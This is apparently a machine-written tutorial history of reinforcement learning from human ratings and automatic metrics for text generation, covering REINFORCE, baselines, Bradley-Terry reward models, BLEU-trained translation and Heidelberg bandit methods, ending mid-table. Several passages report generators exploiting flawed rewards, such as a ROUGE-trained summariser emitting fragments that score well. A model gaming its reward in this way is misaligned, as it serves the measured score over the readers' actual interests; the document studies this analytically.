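# How text generators learned from human ratings: from bandit feedback to Christiano 2017 and Stiennon 2020

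## How a text generator learns from a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a program on people's judgements of what it produces. A person gives a translation three stars out of five, or picks the better of two summaries, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make well-judged texts more likely. The person never has to write the correct text. For text, the methods took shape between about 2015 and 2020 in two research communities. Researchers in machine translation, many of them at Heidelberg University, started from the score a user might give to a single translation. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind started from games and simulated robots, asking people to compare two short clips of behaviour, and OpenAI later applied the technique to text. Today, RLHF usually refers to the work that grew out of the games and robots.

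Both communities drew on the same small stock of mathematics, and the core of it is decades older than either.

### The generator as a probability distribution

A text generator takes an input x, such as a German sentence, and produces an output y, such as an English translation. It is a function with up to millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output. It builds that probability token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

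p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the generator is translating the German idiom "Das ist mir Wurst" (literally "that is sausage to me"), which means "I don't care". It gives probability 0.4 to "I" as the first word, 0.625 to "don't" after "I", and 0.8 to "care" after "I don't". Leaving aside the marker that ends the sentence, "I don't care" then has probability 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.2. In reinforcement learning, the distribution over all possible outputs for a given input is called a policy.

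With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible texts of twenty tokens. Nobody can list them all, let alone judge them, and most of the technique described below exists to avoid having to.

Supervised training is the usual way to set the parameters. Each input comes with a reference text written by a competent person, and the algorithm raises the log-probability of that reference, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This works very well when references exist. In her Heidelberg doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer (2020) writes that producing references takes professional translators or skilled bilinguals, and that a good system needs millions of sentence pairs. Parliaments, news sites and web crawls supply such pairs for some kinds of text, but far fewer for the product listings and private messages that many users of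 a translation service want to read.

Judging a text is easier than writing one, so someone who could not translate a sentence well can often still tell whether a translation makes sense or served its purpose. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, describe ratings as fast and cheap to collect from non-professionals, and hope that quantity makes up for how little each one conveys. A star rating is one number about one text, which is far less information than a reference gives by picking out one text among 10⁸⁹. In her thesis, Kreutzer criticizes earlier studies of learning from people for leaving the cost and effort of feedback out of their analysis, and adds that a strenuous task may reduce a rater's attention and accuracy.

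### Expected reward and its gradient

The reward r(y) is the number that training tries to raise, whatever its source. Because the generator draws its outputs at random from p(y|x), training can only raise the average over those draws, the expected reward:

J = Σ p(y|x) r(y), summed over all outputs y

For a worked example, pretend that the generator has only three possible translations of the sausage sentence, with one logit for each.

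| Translation | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is sausage to me | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.13 |
| That is not important for me | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | +0.042 |
| I don't care | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | +0.088 |

The expected reward is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46. To raise it, the algorithm needs the gradient, written ∇J: the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases J fastest. Differentiating the sum directly gives Σ r(y) ∇p(y|x), which is useless in practice, since it requires a reward for every possible text. A small identity from calculus rescues the situation. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

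∇J = Σ p(y|x) r(y) ∇log p(y|x)

This is now an average over the generator's own outputs, so sampling can estimate it. The algorithm draws one text y, obtains its reward r(y), and changes the parameters by a small learning rate times r(y) ∇log p(y|x). Over many repetitions, these steps follow the true gradient on average. This method is called the policy gradient. It uses the reward only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate the reward or write a formula for it, and a person can supply it.

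In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named the method REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the characteristic eligibility is ∇log p, and the offset is explained below. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to that gradient when all parameters share one learning rate.

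The derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to a candidate's logit is 1 minus the candidate's probability if the algorithm drew that candidate, and minus its probability if the algorithm drew another. Multiplying by the reward and averaging over the draws gives a gradient on each logit equal to the candidate's probability times the gap between its reward and the expected reward. For the three translations, the sausage sentence gets 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.46) = −0.13, the middling one 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.46) = +0.042, and "I don't care" 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.46) = +0.088. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves the probabilities to about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and the expected reward to about 0.487.

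A real generator has logits for individual tokens rather than whole sentences, and the reward arrives only when the text is complete. Williams also covered this case, in which a network runs for several steps and receives a single reward at the end. The log-probability of the text is a sum over its tokens, so each token's term is multiplied by the same reward. In "That is not important for me", the clumsy "for" gets as much credit as the correct "important". The differences between words emerge only over many samples, as the same words appear in better and worse sentences. Kreutzer lists credit assignment among the main obstacles to reinforcement learning for translation.

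Another obstacle is that the algorithm can only reward outputs it samples. If "I don't care" had a probability of one in a billion, the generator would almost never produce it, so raters would almost never have the chance to score it. Translation researchers therefore start from a generator that has already had supervised training, usually on a different kind of text, so that its early samples are at least plausible.

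### The baseline

The average update is right, but single updates can be badly wrong. Half the time, the algorithm in the example draws the sausage sentence. Its reward of 0.2 is poor but positive, so the update *raises* its logit by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and lowers the logits of both better translations. These errors average out only because the better translations produce larger updates when the algorithm draws them.

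The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, Williams's "offset", from the reward and use (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y|x). With b = 0.46, the same unlucky draw changes the sausage logit by (0.2 − 0.46) × 0.5 = −0.13 and raises the other two by 0.078 and 0.052, as intended. The average update stays the same because the baseline subtracts b Σ p ∇log p = b Σ ∇p, which is zero since probabilities always sum to one. This holds as long as b does not depend on the output drawn, though it may depend on the input and on past rewards.

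The baseline does make the updates vary less from sample to sample. Summed over the three logits, the variance of the single-sample updates is about 0.224 without a baseline and 0.029 with it, nearly eight times less. When a person has to judge each sample, this greatly reduces the number of judgements needed.

In practice nobody knows the expected reward, so researchers subtract a running average of recent rewards instead, as Kreutzer and her co-authors did. Williams's theorem gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, and he reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with past rewards works better.

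The early translation papers minimise a loss, while later ones maximise a reward r. If the loss is 1 − r, the average update is the same, but each individual update is the one that reward maximisation would give with a baseline fixed at 1. It makes every sampled output with a less than perfect score less likely, and the lower the score, the stronger the update. Kreutzer found in her experiments that rewards worked better for neural generators and losses for the older log-linear ones.

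### Where the number comes from

Four kinds of signal recur in this literature, and it is easy to blur them.

- A reference is a correct output that a person wrote. For the idiom it might be "It's all the same to me".
- A rating is a human score for a single output, such as two stars out of five for the sausage sentence. The literature also calls it cardinal or scalar feedback.
- A comparison is a human choice of the better of two or more outputs, for instance "I don't care" over the sausage sentence. Other names are preference and ordinal feedback.
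- An automatic metric is a program that scores an output. The usual one in translation, BLEU, measures how many word sequences the output shares with a reference.

A metric takes little effort to run, but it still needs references and can misjudge. For example, the sausage sentence shares the words "to me" with the reference "It's all the same to me", while "I don't care" shares none. Researchers still use metrics, and one use is simulating human ratings. They hide the reference from the learner, compute a score from it, and use that score in place of a person's rating. This allows thousands of rounds of practice without hiring anyone.

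Raters use the same scale differently. One rater may give three translations 1, 2 and 3 stars while a more generous one gives them 3, 4 and 5, even though the two agree completely about the order and the distances. Kreutzer and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's spread. Comparisons avoid this problem, but a choice between two translations doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons for their game and robot tasks because they found them easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

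The amount of feedback per input also matters. A user of a translation service sees one translation and scores it, so the learner gets no correct answer and no score for any alternative. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout from the lever he pulled.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The policy gradient needs a number for each text, and a comparison is not a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It gives each output a score s and turns two scores into a probability that people prefer one output to the other:

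P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

If "I don't care" scores 0.9 and the sausage sentence scores 0.2, then exp(0.9) is about 2.46, exp(0.2) is about 1.22, and the probability that a rater prefers "I don't care" is 2.46 / 3.68, or 0.67. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win.

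Researchers use the formula to find the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, by minimising the total of −log P over those choices. With the scores above, a rater who picks "I don't care" adds a penalty of 0.40. One who picks the sausage sentence adds 1.10, and reducing that penalty pulls the two scores closer together. Comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the resulting scale, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them as rewards.

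A reward model, here a neural network, is trained on human judgements to predict the reward of outputs that nobody has judged. (Kreutzer and colleagues call it a reward estimator.) It can be trained on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry penalty, or on ratings, using regression to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. Heidelberg University's *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a set of lecture slides, presents both methods and cites Christiano's paper for the use of Bradley-Terry scores as rewards. Both methods produce a function that takes a text and returns a number.

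The alternative is direct reward, which uses the human or simulated score itself to update the generator. Each score applies only to the text that received it. After an update, the generator produces different texts, which have no scores. Christiano and colleagues considered direct human reward prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model can score as many new texts as training requires. Kreutzer and colleagues add that predicting a rating is probably simpler than translating, so it makes sense to use scarce ratings for that first.

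But training now raises a *prediction* of human judgement, and the policy gradient follows that prediction even where it is wrong. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives the sausage sentence 1.0 instead of 0.2. The expected reward becomes 0.86, the gradient on the sausage logit changes from −0.13 to +0.07, and training makes the worst of the three translations more likely while the measured reward rises. Kreutzer and colleagues guarded against this by sampling close to the generator's most probable outputs, so that it would rarely produce texts unlike those the reward model had trained on. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Later work on language models added a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the policy moves from its starting model.

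### The two lines by date

Machine translation:

- 2015: Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy; online in January 2016 as *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016)
- June 2016: Sokolov, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lo, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016)
- April 2017: Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017)
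- 2017: Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber; Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler
- 2018: Kreutzer, Khadivi, Matusov and Riezler; Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler
- 2020: Kreutzer's thesis; in November, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020)

Games and robotics, then language models:

- 2009: Knox and Stone
- 2011: Pilarski and colleagues; Akrour and colleagues
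- 2012: Wilson and colleagues
- 2017: Christiano, Leike and colleagues
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues

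## Automatic metrics as the reward

Translation researchers were training systems to raise an automatic score more than ten years before the first bandit paper from Heidelberg. A computer can calculate such a score in a fraction of a second, as often as training requires. How useful this is depends on how closely the score matches readers' judgments of the text.

### Computing BLEU

BLEU, introduced in 2002, compares a translation with a reference by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Suppose the reference is "the committee will vote on the budget on Friday" and the translation is "the committee will vote on the budget Friday", which drops the second "on". For each n from 1 to 4, the precision is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts only as often as it appears in the reference, so a translation that repeated "the"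 eight times would get credit for two.

Here all 8 single words match, along with 6 of the 7 pairs, 5 of the 6 triples and 4 of the 5 runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions:

(8/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5)^(1/4) = (4/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.869

Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a translation that says only "the committee" contains no errors. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If a translation of c words is shorter than its reference of r words, the penalty is exp(1 − r/c); otherwise it is 1. In the example it is exp(1 − 9/8) ≈ 0.882, and the BLEU score is 0.869 × 0.882 ≈ 0.77. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100, which here is 77.

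The geometric mean works badly for single sentences, because one zero makes the whole score zero. "On Friday the committee votes on the budget" is a good translation, but it shares no run of four words with the reference and so scores 0. This rarely matters for a whole test set, where the counts come from thousands of sentences. But training needs a score for each sentence, so researchers smooth the formula. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) uses BLEU+1, which adds 1 to the number of matches and to the total for pairs and longer runs. Google's researchers used a related score called GLEU, which pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of their precision and their recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the translation contains.

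| Translation | BLEU | BLEU+1 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will vote on the budget Friday | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| the committee will vote against the budget on Friday | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| on Friday the committee votes on the budget | 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Smoothing removes the zero, but the translation that misreports the vote still scores higher in every column than the one that gets it right. BLEU allows several references, and a second one that put Friday first would help, but most training data has only one.

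### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers sometimes call an automatic metric a dense reward and a human rating a sparse one. They can mean two different things by this.

One advantage of automatic metrics is the supply of scores. A program can score every output the generator samples, as long as the input has a reference. In one of the experiments described below, the researchers drew 100 translations for each source sentence and had 2.56 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, so a single pass over the data could require 256 million scores, more than any group of raters could provide.

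The other is position within the text. BLEU gives one number for a complete text, like a star rating, but a program can also score an unfinished text. The change in score when a word is added can then serve as the reward for that word. With GLEU, the rewards for the nine words of "the committee will vote against the budget on Friday" are 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 thirtieths. The reward for "against" is zero, and the next three words get less than they otherwise would because the n-grams that include the mistake don't match. The nine rewards add up to 20/30, the score of the complete sentence. A person could grade unfinished texts too, but would have to judge nine fragments to rate this one short sentence.

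Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, rewarded each word in this way, using a smoothed BLEU. Splitting the score across words does not change which policy is best, and they report only moderate gains from it. The other neural systems in this section gave each text a single score. So the main advantage of a metric over human ratings was that it could score many more texts.

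### From statistical to neural translation

Before neural networks, statistical translation systems ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as how probable each phrase translation was and how fluent the English sounded. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) chose the weights that gave the best score on the automatic metric itself. Chung and Galley, in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, later described his method, known as MERT, as often the preferred one.

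MERT works on a fixed list of candidates for each sentence and adjusts one weight at a time. Suppose candidate A scores 1 + 2w and candidate B scores 3 + w, where w is the weight being adjusted. B ranks first when w is below 2, and A ranks first when it is above 2. The metric depends only on the top candidate, so it can change only at w = 2. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) describes the general procedure, which computes the exact error for every value of the weight, combines the results over all sentences and picks the best value. The procedure uses no sampling or gradient and suits a linear model with a modest number of weights, but a neural network has millions of parameters and its scores are not linear in any of them.

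Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the policy gradient instead, to address two problems they saw with supervised training. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that a generator learns to continue a reference text but in use has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. The second is that supervised training works on the probability of one word at a time, while the generator's output is evaluated with a metric on the whole text.

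Their first attempt, REINFORCE from a random starting point, did not converge in a reasonable time because random texts almost never receive a useful reward. Their algorithm, MIXER, starts with a supervised generator and applies the policy gradient only to the last two or three words of each text, while the earlier words still get supervised training. It then extends the policy gradient backwards a few words at a time until it covers the whole text.

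The scores rose on all three of their tasks. BLEU went from 17.74 to 20.73 on about 153,000 sentence pairs from German and English subtitles of TED talks, and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. For news headlines the researchers used ROUGE-2, a summarization metric that measures the share of the reference's word pairs found in the output. It went from 13.01 to 16.22.

A month later, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) adapted an older statistical method in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. Their loss is the negative of smoothed BLEU, and the risk is its expected value, so minimising the risk maximises the expected reward. For each source sentence, they drew up to 100 translations, removed duplicates and added the reference. They then raised each candidate's probability to a power α, which they set to 0.005, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. As a result, a candidate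 a thousand times as probable as another gets only about 3.5% more weight. The update compares each candidate's loss with the weighted average over the sample, which serves as the baseline.

On five Chinese–English test sets, BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points. It rose much less for English–French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and English–German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the Chinese–English data had four references per sentence, while the others had one. This fits the committee example, in which a good paraphrase scored zero against a single reference.

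Bahdanau and colleagues added a second network, the critic. For every word that could come next, it predicts how much more reward the text will earn if the generator picks that word and then continues as usual. The update can therefore raise or lower the probability of every word in the vocabulary at once, including words the generator did not sample. To make its predictions, the critic takes as input the reference used to compute the reward, which a learner with only user ratings would not have.

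On the TED data, their method improved BLEU by 2.3 points when the generator took the most probable word at each step, and by 1.0 with beam search, which follows several partial translations in parallel and picks the best. On more than 12 million English–French pairs, the gains were 1.5 points without beam search and 0.4 with it. The critic sometimes predicted very high scores for words that the generator almost never produced, and training failed to converge until the researchers added a penalty that pulled the critic's predictions towards their mean.

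MIXER and minimum risk training appeared in November and December 2015, just before the first Heidelberg bandit paper went online, and Bahdanau's paper came in July 2016, a month after the second. The neural methods that used metrics as the reward therefore developed alongside the bandit papers, and the claim that metrics came before human ratings is fully true only of the statistical work that began with Och.

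### When the score rose and readers disagreed

Ranzato's team evaluated MIXER with the same metrics they had used to train it. A rise in BLEU after training on BLEU shows that the algorithm works, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer the translations. Shen and colleagues asked two evaluators to compare 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced which. One evaluator preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and supervised training in 22%. For the other, the figures were 53% and 25%. Margins this large would rarely arise by chance, so in this case readers did see an improvement.

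Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues at Google ran a larger check in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They first trained a supervised system on 36 million English–French sentence pairs for about six days on 96 graphics processors. They then trained it for another three days with policy gradients, using GLEU as the reward, the average of 15 samples as the baseline and a small share of the supervised objective to keep training stable. With eight models combined, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, then a record on that test set. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and their average score fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

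The Google team offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The first two are quite plausible, since Shen's evaluators were judging a difference several times as large. The translations still had room to improve, since the human references scored 4.82.

The team could have got about half of the BLEU gain without reinforcement learning, by tuning two search settings. With plain beam search, the policy gradient raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0. After the engineers tuned the search to favour translations of the right length that covered the whole source sentence, the supervised system scored 31.4 and the policy-gradient system 32.2, so the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. On English–German, the policy gradient didn't help single models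 at all (24.67 before, 24.60 after). Google left it out of its experiments on production data, citing the doubt about whether it improved translations or only BLEU.

The gap was clear in summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summary generator on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference, even if other words come between them. The baseline was the reward for the summary the generator produced by taking its most probable word at each step. They also trained a third model on a mixture of the ROUGE reward and the supervised objective. For 100 articles, five crowd workers then graded each summary from 1 to 10.

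| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well and then breaks up into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. The fragments did little to lower the score because they consist of words that a reference summary on the subject is likely to contain, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether sentences are complete. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

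The mixed objective fixed this. Its supervised part keeps the generator close to ordinary sentences, while the reward pulls it towards the reference's content. The KL penalty later played much the same role as the supervised part in work with learned rewards. Readers liked the mixed model's summaries best, although their ROUGE scores were lower than those of the reward-only model. The paper's abstract credits both the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and the favourable human evaluation to "our model", but the score came from the reward-only version and the favourable evaluation was of the mixed one.

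Paulus's result is stronger evidence than Google's of a mismatch between the metric and quality. Readability fell by more than two and a half points on a ten-point scale while ROUGE went up. If ROUGE were merely insensitive to quality, readability would have stayed about the same, so training had led the model to produce texts that ROUGE overrates.

### Whether the reward teaches anything new

Supervised systems kept improving, and by the end of the decade it was harder to show that metric rewards added anything. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning had brought some gains in isolated experiments but struggled to improve stronger systems, especially those that already used back-translation, which makes extra training pairs by machine-translating text in one language. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) were more hopeful in *A Study of Reinforcement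 Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They called the training unstable, but combined it with single-language text and reported the best result yet on a standard Chinese–English test.

Leshem Choshen and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), arguing that minimum risk training, as researchers practise it, does not maximise expected reward because it rescales the probabilities over a small sample of candidates. Other methods do aim to maximise expected reward, but they take far too long to promote a translation that the supervised generator gives a low probability. Training would then help mainly where the generator was already close to the right answer. They also suspect that the gains come from a change in the shape of the distribution and have little to do with the reward.

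A small example shows how the shape of the probability distribution could matter. If a generator gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three translations with rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected reward is 0.67. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, which raises the expected reward to 0.76. The increase comes only from shifting probability to the translation that was already ranked first. The order of the translations is the same, so the generator has learned nothing about which one is better.

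Samuel Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They tested the claims in a wider range of settings, including adapting a system to a new kind of text, and reported evidence against them. Their results depended heavily on how widely the generator explored and how they scaled the rewards. A weak result could therefore come from a poor configuration rather than a useless reward.

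The earlier papers contain evidence for both sides. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that their generator tended to become nearly deterministic, at which point the gradient vanished. They also found that training on a generator's own samples reduced overfitting, so a noisier method beat their main one on the small TED dataset. They admitted that this made it hard to tell how much of the gain came from better use of the reward. These observations support the suspicion that something other than the reward caused part of the improvement.

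But a change of shape alone cannot explain why the choice of metric matters so much. When Ranzato and colleagues trained headline generators on ROUGE, the ROUGE score reached 16.22, but BLEU fell to 5.80, below the supervised model's 8.16. When they trained on BLEU, BLEU reached 9.32 and ROUGE 15.1. Shen and colleagues reached 36.71 BLEU on their Chinese–English validation data by training on BLEU, but 30.14 by training on TER, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. If the reward carried no information, the choice of metric should have made little difference. The generator evidently learns something from the reward, but it may be fairly shallow, such as how long a text should be, since BLEU penalises short outputs and ROUGE-2, as a measure of recall, tends to favour long ones.

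### Metrics as rewards for large models

Newer metrics replace counts of shared words with a neural network. Google trained one of them, BLEURT, on human ratings of translations, so it closely resembles a reward model. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used several metrics as the loss in minimum risk training to compare their effects on the generator. With BLEURT, the generator learned to produce a single output that scores well whatever the reference is, which the title calls a universal translation. So a metric that agrees better with people on ordinary translations can still be a worse target for training.

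*BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU as the reward for teaching large language models to follow general instructions, a task where far more answers are acceptable than in translation. The method starts from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and trains them with GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward is the answer's BLEU score against a single reference. The method also performed well when other language models had written all the references, so it can avoid the expense of having people write them.

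On creative writing tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 66.7 after training on BLEU, 67.2 after training with the same algorithm on a learned reward model, and 60.4 after supervised training. The paper describes all three scores as similar, though the supervised score seems too low for that. The close match between BLEU and the reward model is more surprising, because creative writing has the widest range of good answers and a single reference might be expected to hurt most there. This result doesn't contradict Google's experience, because the two models started from very different points. Google's system had already trained on its references until it stopped improving, so rewarding overlap with them could add little, while a base model still has most of the task to learn.

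*BLEUBERI* also includes the kind of control that the dispute over translation called for. It repeated the training with random rewards and found no meaningful gain in instruction following, so the improvement on this task did depend on what BLEU measured. Other researchers, however, have reported large improvements in mathematical reasoning when they trained Qwen models on random rewards.

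## One score for one whole text as a bandit problem

Every method in the previous section needed a reference for each training sentence. Bandit feedback is one score for the one text a user sees, with no reference. The theory of learning from it gets its name and some of its mathematics from gambling.

### From slot machines to sentences

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with different average payouts, which he doesn't know. If he always plays the machine that has paid best so far, he may miss a better one, but if he keeps trying the others, he wastes money on bad ones. Researchers call the first strategy exploitation and the second exploration. With ten machines, he can manage the problem by pulling each lever a hundred times and comparing the averages.

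In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy put a translation system in the gambler's place. ("Structured prediction" means predicting something with many interdependent parts, such as a sentence or a parse tree.) Each round has three steps:

1. An input arrives.
2. The system outputs one text.
3. One score for that text comes back.

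The gambler's usual approach is to keep a separate average for each lever, which fails here because every possible output is a lever and there are too many to try any of them twice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) count about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs for a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. The algorithm gets to test one of them before it moves on to a different sentence with its own set of outputs.

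A score for one text therefore has to change the probability of other texts, which happens if the texts share parameters. Suppose the system has a feature that marks word-for-word translations of idioms. One bad score for "That is sausage to me" lowers the weight of that feature and makes such translations less likely in every later sentence. Contextual bandit methods share parameters, but most were designed for choosing among a small set of options, and Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy judged that they would not scale easily to whole sentences.

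Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) published a parallel formulation in the same year, the structured contextual bandit, in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*. Their example is the front page of a busy website, where the choice of items and their positions, sizes and fonts all depend on each other, and the visitor's reaction gives one signal for the whole page. Nguyen and colleagues credit both groups.

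Earlier translation work had also used weak feedback. In *Machine Translation with Binary Feedback*, Saluja, Lane and Zhang (2012) trained a system on yes-or-no judgements of whether a translation was good, using a large-margin method, which pushes the scores of good and bad candidates apart. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy cite a 2014 version of this work. In the slides for a 2016 conference talk, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues credit the Heidelberg algorithm's central update jointly to their own 2015 paper and to 2009 work by Branavan and colleagues on learning to carry out actions.

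### The algorithm line by line

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy wrote their algorithm for a log-linear system, the kind that ranks candidates by a weighted sum of features. Each candidate y for an input x has a list of feature values φ(x, y), the system has a list of weights w, and the probability p(y|x) is proportional to exp(w · φ(x, y)). The feedback is a loss Δ(y) between 0 (perfect) and 1 (useless), so the reward is 1 − Δ(y). The algorithm has eight lines:

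1. Take a schedule of learning rates γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on.
2. Set the starting weights w₀.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 for each round t.
4. Observe an input xₜ.
5. Compute E[φ], the average of the feature values over all candidates, weighted by their current probabilities.
6. Draw one output ỹ at random from p(y|xₜ).
7. Obtain the feedback Δ(ỹ).
8. Set wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γₜ Δ(ỹ) (φ(xₜ, ỹ) − E[φ]).

Line 8 compares the features of the sampled text with the average features and moves the weights away from the difference. A perfect translation leaves the weights unchanged. For a log-linear model, φ(x, ỹ) − E[φ] equals ∇log p(ỹ|x), so the update is REINFORCE with a loss in place of a reward.

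In line 7, the user supplies the loss. Ordinary training measures the loss as the distance from a reference, but the Heidelberg researchers dropped the reference from the formula. This also removes the assumption that there is a single right answer, since a user can give zero loss to several different translations.

Line 6 handles exploration. As *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* explains, a generator with a nearly flat distribution shows users almost random outputs, while one with a sharp peak shows them its most probable outputs. Training sharpens the distribution, so the generator gradually shifts from exploration to exploitation without a separate rule. But a generator that starts with a sharp peak in the wrong place will explore very little, which is one reason the supervised starting point matters so much.

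Lines 5 and 6 can be hard to compute when there are too many candidates to list. Some log-linear models have a structure that allows an exact average, and for the others the researchers estimate it by sampling. To draw a candidate, they add random noise to the model's scores and take the top one, which gives an approximate sample. Sampling is simpler in the neural version of the algorithm, because a neural generator can draw an exact sample one word at a time. This version replaces φ − E[φ] with the network's ∇log p and otherwise keeps the same loop.

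### Why one sample is right on average

The three translations of "Das ist mir Wurst" show how a single score can be enough. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so their losses are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, each translation has one feature of its own, so its weight is its logit and E[φ] is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The table lists the vector s = Δ(ỹ)(φ(ỹ) − E[φ]) for each possible draw. The algorithm multiplies s by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

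| Sampled translation | Probability | Loss | s for "sausage" | s for "not important" | s for "don't care" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is sausage to me | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| That is not important for me | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| I don't care | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.13 | −0.042 | −0.088 |

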